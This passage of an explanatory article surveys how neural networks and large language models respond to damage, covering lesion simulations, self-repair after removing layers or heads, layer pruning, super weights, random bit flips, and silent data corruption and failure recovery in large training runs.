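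To explain this, they analysed a simpler version without feedback between units. An object's name and its picture should produce similar activity in the network, so they measured that similarity on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. If the match was perfect before the damage, and a fraction L of the connections on the left and R of those on the right survive, the average similarity is about (L² + R²)/(L + R).

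The squares appear because damage has two effects. It distorts a half's signal, making it less similar to L or R, and it weakens the signal, so that half counts for less in the total. If one half loses all its connections, the similarity is (1 + 0)/1 = 1, because the intact half alone determines the result. If both halves lose half their connections, the similarity is (0.25 + 0.25)/1 = 0.5, because both signals are distorted and count equally.

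The formula also implies that partial damage to a component can do more harm than losing it entirely. Removing 50% of the connections on one side lowers the similarity to 0.83, and removing the rest brings it back to 1. However, similarity is only a rough guide to accuracy, and the full model got somewhat worse when it lost one side.

The result also depends on how the damage occurs. When Schapiro and colleagues removed whole units from the simpler network instead of connections, one-sided and two-sided damage had the same effect. A missing unit sends nothing, whereas a unit that has lost some of its connections keeps sending a distorted signal. To test unit removal in the version with feedback, they needed 400 hidden units instead of 64. Small networks often spread information unevenly, so losing one particular unit can have a large effect.

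Training data can matter as much as a network's design in determining which knowledge damage affects most. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, repeated earlier work on a network that names animals and man-made objects. With one set of training examples, cutting connections impaired naming of both categories about equally, while adding random noise to the weights impaired naming of animals more. With another set, cutting connections impaired naming of man-made objects more. The network's design was the same each time, so this difference could not have been predicted from the design alone.

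## What happens when parts of a trained language model are removed or corrupted

Most of the damaged networks described so far had a few dozen or a few hundred units. Language models have billions of weights, and the connections between their layers limit the damage from losing a whole layer.

### The residual stream

In a simple layered network, if one layer outputs only zeros, later layers get no information about the original input, because each layer receives only the output of the layer before it.

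Nearly all language models use a design called the transformer, which avoids this. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each layer takes the list, computes an output of the same length, and adds it to the list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In symbols, layer l does the following:

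z(l) = z(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here z(l) is the stream after layer l. The term a(l) is the output of the layer's attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term m(l) is the output of its MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. The final stream is therefore the starting list plus the outputs of all the layers.

If layer 10 outputs zeros, layer 11 receives the stream that left layer 9. The sum has lost one term, much as the associative memory loses terms when its weights disappear. But here, later layers calculate their outputs from the stream, so a missing term changes those outputs too.

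Information can go through each layer or around it, so a model with three layers has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 routes from input to output, and removing one layer leaves four. Veit and colleagues found in 2016 that image networks of this type behave like collections of shallower networks, in which the routes that matter most are short.

At the end, the model normalises the stream (rescales it to a standard size) and calculates a score called a logit for every possible next token. Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

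### The Hydra effect

Because the final stream is a sum, researchers can calculate each layer's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the logit of the predicted token. They can also measure the layer's total effect by removing its output, running the rest of the model again, and seeing how far the logit falls. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because later layers have lost something they normally use.

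McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that removing a layer usually lowered the right answer's score by less than the layer had directly contributed to it. They studied a language model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They removed a layer's contribution by replacing its output with its output for a different prompt. Later layers then changed their own outputs, which partly made up for the loss. For example, when they removed the attention output of layer 18 in one case, the attention output of layer 20 added much more to the right answer than before. The effect is named after the mythical monster that grows new heads in place of severed ones.

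Part of the compensation came from other layers doing more. Another part came from some late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the leading token, and lowered it less once the layer that had promoted the token was gone. For layers in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, but this figure doesn't hold for the earliest or last layers. The earliest layers have almost no direct effect on the logit because their outputs mainly feed later layers, yet removing them lowered it a lot. The last layers have few layers after them to compensate.

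An earlier study found similar backups in a smaller model and suggested that dropout caused them. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because their model was trained without dropout. They conjecture instead that ordinary training may occasionally break a component, and so favour networks that can cope with the loss.

### How researchers measure self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested smaller parts on ordinary text. An attention layer contains several heads, which work side by side and bring in different information. They removed one head at a time from models of several families and defined self-repair as:

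self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Without compensation, removing the head would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the expected drop.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but on average it was incomplete. It also varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes almost nothing made up for the loss, and sometimes the correct token's logit was higher without the head than with it.

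Some of the effect is just arithmetic. The final normalisation divides the stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the same division leaves everything else larger. If S is the size before the removal and S′ the size after it, and no later layer responds, then:

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit was 15, the head's direct effect was 0.5, and S is 2% larger than S′. The first term adds 0.3 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this a rough indication.

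The definition also counts some changes that are hardly repairs. For example, a head might add 1 to a logit and a later unit might respond by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The definition counts the other 0.7 as self-repair, even though nothing has replaced the head's function. On a given prompt, a few units often produced much of this effect, and the units differed between prompts.

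Some heads may also have real substitutes. Rushing and Nanda discuss the hypothesis that each layer refines the current guess, so that a later head does a job if no earlier head has done it. They found some heads that add less to the answer when their own output is already in the residual stream, which fits this hypothesis. But other heads, including some with very basic jobs, don't seem to have any substitute. The name "self-repair" is misleading if it suggests a mechanism that exists for repair, because at least some of the effect is a byproduct of the model's arithmetic. There is no reason to expect a byproduct to cover every kind of damage.

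### Removing whole layers

Engineers sometimes delete many of a model's layers at once to make it cheaper to run, a method called layer pruning. As they delete more layers, accuracy often stays fairly level and then collapses. In *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in Llama3-8B and Llama2-7B, which have 32 layers each, and Qwen3-4B, which has 36. All of their tests used multiple-choice questions.

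To find the depth at which a model starts to favour the right answer, they applied the model's final normalisation and output step to the stream after each layer, as if that layer were the last. They then subtracted the highest logit among the wrong options from the logit of the correct option. For example, if the correct option has a logit of 2.0 and the highest wrong one has 3.5, the result is −1.5. The decision margin is the average of this difference over all questions, so it is positive when the correct option leads on average.

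The margin stayed negative through the early layers, then jumped above zero at layer 18 in Llama3-8B, layer 19 in Llama2-7B and layer 30 in Qwen3-4B. In roughly the first 13 layers of Llama3-8B, one option dominated the intermediate predictions regardless of the question. Predictions then spread over the other options before the correct one took the lead.

The layers after the jump acted as a buffer. When Shi and colleagues removed only these layers, the margin shrank but stayed positive at the output. Once they also removed earlier layers, the margin stayed negative throughout and accuracy collapsed. The buffer makes up about 40% of the depth of the two Llama models but only 16.7% of Qwen3-4B, which collapsed after far fewer removals.

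Across models and tasks, the depth of the jump had a correlation of −0.96 with the share of layers that a model could lose, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. But there were only three models, and the jump comes at almost the same depth in two of them, so the correlation probably reflects mostly the difference between Qwen3-4B and the Llamas.

The order of removal supports the general picture, but it also shows that some layers in the supposed buffer are much less dispensable than others. At each step, Shi and colleagues removed the layer that changed the stream least, and they restarted from a better version if accuracy dropped sharply. The first 11 layers missing from Llama3-8B were layers 18 to 28. The version that also lacked layer 17 had collapsed. However, all three models still had their last two layers when half of their layers were gone. In Qwen3-4B, the procedure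 had removed only three of the layers behind the jump when it removed layer 2.

Shi and colleagues also removed one or two layers at a time from Llama3-8B. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene, and BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a passage.

| Layers removed | Average of seven tests | HellaSwag | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 73.7% | 65.0% | 78.6% |
| 19 | 75.9% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
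| 17 | 68.7% | 47.4% | 81.2% |
| 18 and 19 | 66.6% | 51.0% | 77.8% |
| 17 and 18 | 59.2% | 37.6% | 78.0% |

Losing layer 17 was far worse than losing layer 19 on HellaSwag but made no difference on BoolQ, so which layer matters most depends on the task. The table also shows that one loss can make a model less able to tolerate another. The model without layer 19 had the highest average, but once layer 18 was gone, losing layer 19 as well lowered the average by another seven points.

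Further training on examples partly restored the jump when 37.5% of the layers of Llama3-8B had been removed. With one or two more layers removed (40.6% or 43.8%), the same training raised the margin but not above zero. Shi and colleagues conclude that too little depth was left. That can't be the whole explanation, because models built with only 16 layers can learn to answer multiple-choice questions. More likely, the surviving layers had learned to work as part of a deeper network, and three passes through the training examples weren't enough to reorganise them.

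Comparing a damaged model's average internal activity with that of an intact copy could miss a complete failure. When Llama3-8B had collapsed after losing half of its layers, its final residual stream, averaged over all tokens, most resembled the intact model's stream after layer 24. But at the token where the model gives its answer, the stream resembled only that of layer 9.

### Weights that a model cannot lose

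Removing a few particular weights from an 8-billion-weight model can do more harm than removing an entire layer, which contains roughly 200 million weights.

Researchers usually measure this harm with perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts real text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, while one that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a perplexity of 50,000.

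Yu and colleagues reported that some models contain "super weights", single weights whose removal raises perplexity enormously. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment by setting the reported weights to zero. They also measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions where guessing gets about 25% right.

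| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before and after | ARC-Easy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Losing two of its 7 billion weights cut the typical probability OLMo-7B gave the correct next token from about 10% to about 0.002%, yet the model still scored 60.5% on ARC-Easy. The test counts the listed answer with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice, so the model only has to rank a few answers, not write one. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make a badly damaged model look much better than it is. The layer-removal results call for caution for the same reason, since a pruned model might lose the ability to write sensible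 text well before its multiple-choice scores collapse.

Subramanian and colleagues then looked for super weights in five other models by setting the two largest candidates in each to zero. This had no measurable effect, even though the largest weights in one of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, were bigger than those in OLMo-1B. The result shows that size is a poor guide to importance. They also take it as evidence that super weights are not universal, but the five models could still have super weights that a search by size would miss. For the first five models, they had used positions that Yu and colleagues found by looking at activity inside the network.

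Even adjusting super weights can be destructive. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only 100 of the weights they had classed as super weights in OLMo-7B, ARC-Easy accuracy fell to 26.3%. In OLMo-1B, training 4,096 of them also reduced accuracy to about chance, whereas training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers improved it slightly. Super weights seem to work only in combination with the values around them.

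Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, selected weights using a measure that combines a weight's size with its influence on the model's error. Masking about 1,500 of the selected weights in Llama 3.2 3B, or 0.5 per million of the model's weights, brought scores close to zero on most of the four tests, which covered programming, mathematics and everyday reasoning. Masking the same number of weights chosen by size alone, or by influence alone, did far less damage.

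Datta and colleagues also show what the damaged models wrote. One problem asks how much each child gets when Greg and his three younger siblings split $20. With 8,000 weights masked, one version of Qwen3-4B kept repeating the name "Greg". Another, with a different selection of weights masked, wrote a fluent solution that divided the money among three children instead of four, an error that is harder to notice than the repetition.

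### Random bit errors

These are worst-case experiments, because the researchers chose which weights to damage. Radiation, ageing chips and low voltage flip bits regardless of their importance.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one random bit per run in three models with 4 to 9 billion weights. Average accuracy fell by at most 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 points on tasks with written answers. These are considerable losses for a single bit, but they are averages over flips that change a weight by very different amounts. The models stored numbers in a 16-bit format in which some bits set each number's exponent, or scale. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.01 into about 655, while flipping the lowest bit of the number changes it by less than 0.1%.

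The effect of an error also depended on how long it lasted and where it occurred. An error in one calculation can be harmless if the model still produces the right token, whereas a corrupted weight affects every later token. On a programming test, errors in calculations while the models processed the prompt lowered average accuracy from 42.4% to 40.2%, and errors in weights lowered it to 38.2%. In Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy on a science test was 81.3% to 82.2% with errors in any of the first 29 of 32 layers, and 80.2% to 80.4% with errors in the last three. The difference is small but consistent with the self-repair experiments, since a fault near the output has few later layers that could correct it.

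When many bits are flipped at random, the outcome depends heavily on chance. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped about three in every 10,000 bits of the main weights of OPT-125M, a small language model with 125 million weights, or up to about 300,000 bits per trial. In most of the 500 trials, perplexity stayed near normal. In 26 trials (5.2%), it rose above 100, which Liu and Chen count as catastrophic, and in the worst case it reached 6,442.

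The researchers then examined some of the catastrophic trials and tested the flips separately. Single flips could reproduce the collapse, so it did not require many errors. If every collapse came from one such bit, we can estimate how many there are. With 180 of these bits, each with a 0.03% chance of flipping, at least one would flip in about 5.3% of trials. So a model with several hundred million bits of weights might contain only around 180 that can each cause a collapse when flipped. A few dozen test runs could easily miss them.

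The type of failure changes with the error rate. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested several models at error rates from one bit in a trillion to one in 10,000. At low rates, most corrupted answers were fluent but contained faulty reasoning, while at high rates most were meaningless strings of tokens. A slightly damaged model can therefore be harder to recognise as faulty than a badly damaged one, even though it makes fewer mistakes.

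This shift was gradual on mathematics problems, with a stage in which models mixed languages or stopped too early. It was abrupt on programming tasks, where every corrupted answer was nonsense once the error rate rose above one bit in a billion. Wen and colleagues argue that the tasks differed because code has to follow strict rules, while mathematics leaves more room for partial success. That explanation is doubtful because the mathematics problems came from a competition in which each answer is a single number. Wen and colleagues also used different models for the two tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

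Larger models were not consistently more robust. One likely reason is that a fixed error rate produces more errors in a larger model. At one flip per billion bits, a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has about 112 corrupted bits, while a model with 1.5 billion such weights has about 24.

### A planner and a controller

A network's role also affects how well it tolerates errors. In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that plays the video game Minecraft but has the same structure as many robots. A language model, the planner, breaks a task such as making a stone pickaxe into subtasks. A smaller network, the controller, then chooses each movement. The researchers simulated the errors that occur when a chip runs at too low a voltage, which affect the results of calculations but not the stored weights.

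The planner's success rate fell sharply when about two in every 100 million bits were wrong. The controller's success rate did not drop noticeably until about one bit in 10,000 was wrong, an error rate 5,000 times as high.

The controller's advantage is that each of its decisions covers only one step. If it turns the wrong way, it can turn back on the next step, whereas one bad plan can send the agent in the wrong direction for hundreds of steps. The advantage does not come from doing less computation. One run of the planner takes 52 times as many multiplications as one run of the controller, but the planner normally runs only once per task, so over a 1,000-step task the controller does about 19 times as many multiplications as the planner.

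How gracefully the controller degraded depended on the subtask. Success at chopping trees or mining stone dropped abruptly above an error rate of about one in 10,000, while success at hunting chickens or collecting wool declined gradually. Chopping a tree requires a sequence of precise strikes at the same block, and one wrong movement can ruin it. A wrong movement hardly matters while the agent is still looking for a tree.

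### Why spare weights do not rule out a single point of failure

Language models evidently have a lot of spare capacity, since one can keep working after losing a third of its layers or having hundreds of thousands of bits flipped. But spare weights only protect against faults whose effects stay small compared with the other values they are added to.

Changing a weight alters the next result by the size of the change multiplied by the number the weight acts on, and these numbers can be very unequal. In OPT-125M, the fatal bits that Liu and Chen traced all belonged to weights that act on the same channel, meaning the same position in the list of numbers. Values in this channel reached about 6, while those in neighbouring channels mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The same change to a weight therefore did about 30 times as much damage in this channel as in its neighbours. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's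 guarantee has a similar weakness because it depends on the largest weight.

Normalisation can spread the damage. Suppose a stream has 100 channels with values of 1 or −1, and the model divides each value by the root mean square of all of them, which is 1. If one channel drops to zero, the root mean square falls to 0.995, and the other 99 values grow by 0.5%. If a fault instead raises one channel to 1,000, the root mean square becomes about 100, and the other 99 values shrink to a hundredth of their proper size. Normalisation therefore helps to make up for a missing part but makes a wildly wrong part more harmful. Every route through the network shares this step, so going around a damaged layer doesn't avoid it.

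Xie and colleagues think this explains much of the planner's fragility. Like other large language models, it has a few channels with extreme values, and in one example an error there raised the average used in normalisation from 5.36 to 9.93. The controller's values are more even, and in a comparable example an error changed the measure of their spread only from 7.05 to 7.21.

Both groups reduced the problem by rotating the stream, a change of coordinates that spreads extreme values over many channels. With two channels, the values 6 and 0 become about 4.2 and 4.2. Spread evenly over all 768 channels of OPT-125M, a value of 6 becomes about 0.22 in each, which is close to the normal range. Matching changes to the weights keep the intact model's output the same, apart from rounding. Liu and Chen ran 1,000 trials with random bit flips on models protected this way and saw no catastrophic failures.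 The fatal bits are therefore avoidable in large networks, although the tests covered only the main weights and not, for example, those in the normalisation steps.

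## How training continues when machines fail

A corrupted weight in a finished model stays wrong until someone repairs it. Later training steps keep changing the weights, so they can correct an error. They can also build on it, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

### Averaging the work of many machines

To improve a network, a training program calculates the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the network's error would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then moves each weight a small distance in the opposite direction:

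new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The exact gradient depends on every training example, and a language model may have trillions of tokens of training text. At each step, the training program therefore estimates the gradient from a new, small random sample called a batch. This method is called stochastic gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with refinements of this method that add momentum, a running average of recent gradients.

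Large training runs divide each batch among many workers, which are chips or groups of chips. Each worker calculates a gradient from its own examples, and the program averages the results. If each worker's estimate has a random error of typical size s, the average of n workers has an error of about s/√n. Losing 10 of 100 workers raises this error by about 5%, and losing half of them raises it by 41%. The estimate still points in the right direction on average, because the remaining examples are a random sample. But if the lost workers held a particular kind of data, such as all the French documents, the gradient would be biased against learning it.

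A worker that sends wrong numbers can do far more damage than one that sends nothing, as with single units in a network. Suppose ten workers estimate the gradient for one weight. Nine send 1, and a corrupted one sends −1,000. The mean is (9 − 1,000)/10 = −99.1, so the weight moves in the wrong direction, about 99 times as far as it should. If the corrupted worker had crashed instead, the mean of the other nine would have been 1.

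Most training programs reduce the damage by clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient if its length exceeds a limit. In this example, a limit of 1 would turn −99.1 into −1, so the step would have a normal size but still go in the wrong direction.

Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a calculation that is less sensitive to extreme values. The median of the ten reports is 1, the correct answer. This works only if fewer than half of the workers are corrupted and the healthy ones report similar values. But healthy workers may correctly report different values. If one worker has a batch of rare examples and correctly reports 10 while the other nine report 0, the mean is 1 but the median is 0, and the network learns nothing from the rare examples.

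With many workers and normally distributed errors, the median also needs about 57% more workers than the mean to reach the same precision. It takes more communication too, because workers can calculate a mean by passing along a running total, while an exact median requires comparing individual values.

### Why one broken chip can stop a whole run

In standard training, all workers must have identical weights before the next step begins. A step therefore ends only when every worker has contributed, and a worker that stops responding keeps all the others waiting. Large models make this worse because a single copy can occupy many chips, and the copy stops working if any of them fails.

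*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's Llama 3, which trained for 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculations. Meta reported a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours. That is about one failure per GPU every five years, but roughly 470 over the whole run.

The usual protection is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and of the other numbers that training needs, such as the momentum. After a failure, engineers replace the broken machine, load the last checkpoint, and repeat the steps since then. Frequent checkpoints take time to save, while infrequent ones mean more repeated work. If saving takes C minutes, checkpoints are T minutes apart, and failures occur every M minutes on average, the lost share of time is roughly:

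C/T + T/(2M)

The second term accounts for the work lost in a failure, which averages half an interval. With C = 1 minute and M = 167 minutes (Llama 3's 2.78 hours), the best interval is about 18 minutes and the loss is about 11%, plus the time needed to restart. With ten times as many chips, M would fall to 16.7 minutes and the loss would rise to about 35%, even with the best interval. Saving checkpoints in the background reduces the first term but not the second.

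Elastic training avoids some of this loss by continuing with the chips that still work, but the whole run has to pause while the software detects the failure and reorganises the remaining chips.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

DiLoCo is a Google DeepMind method in which several groups of chips, called learners, train separately and combine their results from time to time. Earlier versions still made the learners wait for one another. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed this requirement in April 2026. Their method accepts that the learners' weights will differ slightly, and in return a failure in one learner doesn't stop the rest. It works like this:

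1. Each learner has its own copy of the model and its own share of the data, and it trains without waiting for the others.
2. A central program, the syncer, keeps a shared version of the model. It divides the weights into 24 fragments and updates one fragment per step, so it covers the whole model every 24 steps.
3. For each update, the syncer waits for a minimum number of learners, the quorum. In most of the experiments the quorum was one. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits up to about one more step so that other learners can join, and then leaves out any that have not responded.
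4. The syncer measures how far each learner's fragment has moved from the last shared version and combines these changes.
5. The learners receive the new shared fragment and overwrite their own.

In the fourth step, the syncer weights each learner by tokens × (tokens/steps), counting the tokens and steps since the learner last received the fragment. Suppose a normal learner completes 24 steps of 100 tokens, which gives it a weight of 240,000. A slow learner that completes only 12 such steps gets half that weight. A learner that has lost half its chips and completes 24 steps of 50 tokens gets a quarter, even though it processed as many tokens as the slow one, because smaller batches give noisier gradients.

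Plain averaging would also make the combined change too small. The learners' changes point in almost unrelated directions, and averaging 16 equally long changes at right angles to one another gives a change only a quarter as long. The syncer therefore averages the lengths and directions separately for most of the model.

A learner that returns after a short interruption continues with its slightly outdated weights, and the normal cycle of updates replaces them fragment by fragment. After a longer failure, the learner copies the weights and momentum of a healthy one. It stores any updates that arrive during the transfer and applies them afterwards. The transfer may take at most 24 of the syncer's steps, which limits how outdated the returning learner can be.

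The short extra wait in the third step matters because training can do without some learners at each update, but not nearly all of them. In a test with eight learners of different speeds, waiting for all of them kept the chips usefully busy 84% of the time, and the model averaged 37.6 on image tests. Updating as soon as one learner responded raised useful time to 100% but cut the score to 25.7, because most updates then included only one learner. Adding the extra wait kept useful time at 100% and brought the score back to 37.0.

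### Results with simulated failures

Douillard and colleagues assumed that each chip fails once a year on average. With 2.4 million chips, that means a failure every 13 seconds. The table shows the share of the chips' time that went into useful training:

| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| One elastic group | 88% | 58% | 40% |
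| 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

When a learner has to reorganise after a failure, it stops training but the others continue, as with Apache's separate processes. With 16 learners and 2.4 million chips, some part of the system was training 99% of the time. Each learner had 150,000 chips, and its share of useful time was close to the 88% that a single elastic group of that size achieves.

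The researchers simulated the millions of chips and their failures. They trained real models on roughly a thousand chips, following the simulated schedule by removing and returning learners and shrinking batches to match the missing chips. The percentages in the table are therefore calculations that depend on the assumed failure rates and repair times, while the test scores come from the trained models.

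Average scores on text and image tests changed little despite the failures. A model with 5 billion weights, trained by eight learners at the failure rate of 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for a conventional run without failures. After the same further training, the model that had gone through failures scored lower on a knowledge test (18.3 against 21.4) but higher on mathematics (28.7 against 23.8).

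This comparison does not cover the arrangement that reached 86%. In a smaller experiment at 2.4 million simulated chips, 16 learners scored 53.4 on text and 34.3 on images, while eight learners scored 54.6 and 37.3. The 16 learners scored just as poorly on images without any failures, so the lower score probably comes from dividing training among many learners rather than from the failures. Douillard and colleagues expect larger models and longer training to reduce this gap.

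The simulated chips also failed only by disappearing, which is the easiest failure for the system to handle. None of them sent wrong numbers. The syncer's weighting depends on how much data a learner has processed, so a learner with corrupted results would count as much as a healthy one.

### Silent data corruption

Hardware sometimes calculates a wrong result without signaling an error, a problem called silent data corruption. To study its effect on training, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had taken out of service because of such errors. They ran the same training on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, using software that makes healthy machines produce identical results, so any difference came from the faulty hardware.

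On the worst machine, about 3% of the values coming out of the attention layers were wrong, while others made no errors in the same test. Some wrong values were more than 100 times too large or too small. Yet when the researchers reset the weights to the correct values after every step, the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's length. In a run with 1,000 similar workers, an error of that size in one of them would change the average gradient by only about 0.005%.

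Without these resets, the weights on the faulty machines drifted further and further from those on the healthy one, but the training loss, a measure of prediction error equal to the logarithm of perplexity, remained nearly identical. One machine matched its healthy partner exactly for about 450 steps and then drifted quickly. On most machines the weights drifted at similar speeds, even though some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that a small error can push training onto a different path, and that the shape of the problem then determines how fast the paths separate.

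Drift alone is not necessarily harmful, since shuffling the training data also leads to different weights. The researchers checked this by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, an already trained model, on specific tasks. On CosmosQA, a reading test, a different shuffle on a healthy machine changed 6.7% of the answers, and hardware errors usually changed no more than that.

But fine-tuning on CosmosQA also caused sudden jumps in the loss on some faulty machines. Training can recover from such a jump if enough time remains. On one machine the jump came near the end, and the finished model scored 0%, compared with 90.8% for the model trained on the healthy machine. The same faulty machine produced normal models on two other tasks, so one successful run did not guarantee that the next would succeed.

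In *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, three of the same researchers (Pei, Lausen and Karypis, 2025) trained models on 12 faulty machines to find conditions that make training vulnerable. With a low learning rate, the final loss on the worst machine was only 0.17% higher than on a healthy one. With a rate ten times as high, training broke down completely on one machine, and they counted five cases of clearly worse results. On healthy hardware, however, the high rate gave the lowest loss of the three rates they compared, so the setting that worked best without faults tolerated them worst, as with dropout.

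They also tried limiting each value in the gradient, which is stricter than clipping its overall length. A tight fixed limit prevented the breakdown but noticeably raised the loss on healthy hardware. They suggest that some large gradient values carry useful information. Robust aggregation might raise the loss in the same way, since it also discards extreme values whether or not they are errors.

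These experiments used one machine at a time. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) monitored large training runs at ByteDance for 35 million GPU-hours. Their system, AEGIS, found 18 incidents of silent corruption, or about one every eight days for a run on 10,000 GPUs. Only three had caused a visible training failure, so watching for crashes or invalid numbers would have missed the other 15.

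### Detecting harmful updates and repeating steps

How much damage an error does depends partly on how often it recurs. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, deliberately caused errors on one GPU while training small language models. In one experiment, they flipped a high exponent bit during the gradient calculation and measured the loss after 1,000 steps:

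| Steps with an error | Final loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

Training recovered from occasional errors because many correct steps followed each one. When every step contained an error, it could not recover, and perplexity ended at about 1,600 instead of 74. The effect also depended on the size of the error. Flipping a number's sign or its less significant digits had no noticeable effect on the final loss, but some flips in the exponent produced infinite or invalid values.

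Gradient clipping can fail when the gradient's length is infinite. Clipping multiplies the gradient by the length limit divided by the gradient's actual length, so the multiplier becomes zero and the whole gradient is lost. In a large run, one corrupted worker could therefore waste an entire step's work on thousands of GPUs.

Altenbernd and colleagues built a detector that tracks how much each step changes the weights. If the change jumps, the program repeats the step with the same data. In models with 60 million weights, injected errors raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and repeating suspicious steps brought it back to 3.50. The detector slowed training by about 1%, whereas each undetected error set training back by 30 to 40 steps. But the researchers switched the errors off during the repeated steps, so they did not test what happens if the same error occurs again.

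A detector that looks for sudden jumps can also miss errors whose effects build up slowly. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted different parts of small language models during training in *TrainSDC*. Errors in most parts raised the loss sharply, but the effect then faded. Errors in the values that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to barely changed the loss at first, but left the largest difference at the end.

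The paper's method, TrainSDC, calculates these attention values twice and compares the results. For other parts, it compares each worker's activity with the median of the other workers and repeats the step if one stands out. It uses the median only to detect errors, so training can still use the ordinary mean.

TrainSDC also makes bit flips in the gradient less harmful. Gradient values are usually tiny, so many of their high exponent bits are 0, and flipping one to 1 makes the value enormous. TrainSDC multiplies the values by 32,768 during the calculation and divides by the same number before updating the weights. The scaled values have more exponent bits set to 1, and flipping one of these to 0 shrinks the value almost to zero, which harms training much less than making it enormous.

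Xia and colleagues compared this method with the detector from Altenbernd and colleagues on a model with about a billion weights. Each error event corrupted either 10 or 100,000 values:

| Protection | Added loss, 10 values | Added loss, 100,000 values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.017 | Training broke down |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| TrainSDC | About 0 | 0.0006 |

With the older detector, the smaller errors did about twice as much lasting damage as the larger ones, probably because fewer of them triggered a repeat of the step. TrainSDC slowed training by 1.65% for this model and by 6.76% for a second one. Its tests again assumed that errors would not recur when a step was repeated.

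That assumption is only partly realistic. Every incident that Lei and colleagues confirmed came from a GPU with a lasting defect, but such GPUs make errors only some of the time. One produced a different loss in only one of 50 identical training runs. Repeating a step on a defective GPU will therefore often give the right result, but the GPU can corrupt a later step. AEGIS instead confirms suspected errors while the GPUs would otherwise be idle, so that engineers can remove the faulty one and restart from a checkpoint. It found 13 incidents in the first half of the monitoring period and five in the second, after engineers had removed many of the defective GPUs.

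Those GPUs are hard to find without such monitoring. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance, reports that standard tests miss more than 60% of such devices. In one case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same machines. The loss jumped in six runs, at different steps, and the other four looked normal.

Silent corruption also makes checkpoints less reliable, because a run that continues after an error saves the damaged weights, and restarting from the latest checkpoint restores them. Engineers have to restart from a checkpoint saved before the corruption began, and the loss curve may not show when that was.

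## How damaged robots and aircraft adapt, and where adaptation fails

Adaptation can keep a damaged robot or aircraft working, but a bad adjustment can also make it fail completely. A physical machine can't undo an error by going back to a checkpoint, as a training run can. If a robot falls over while trying a new way of walking, its next attempt starts from the ground.

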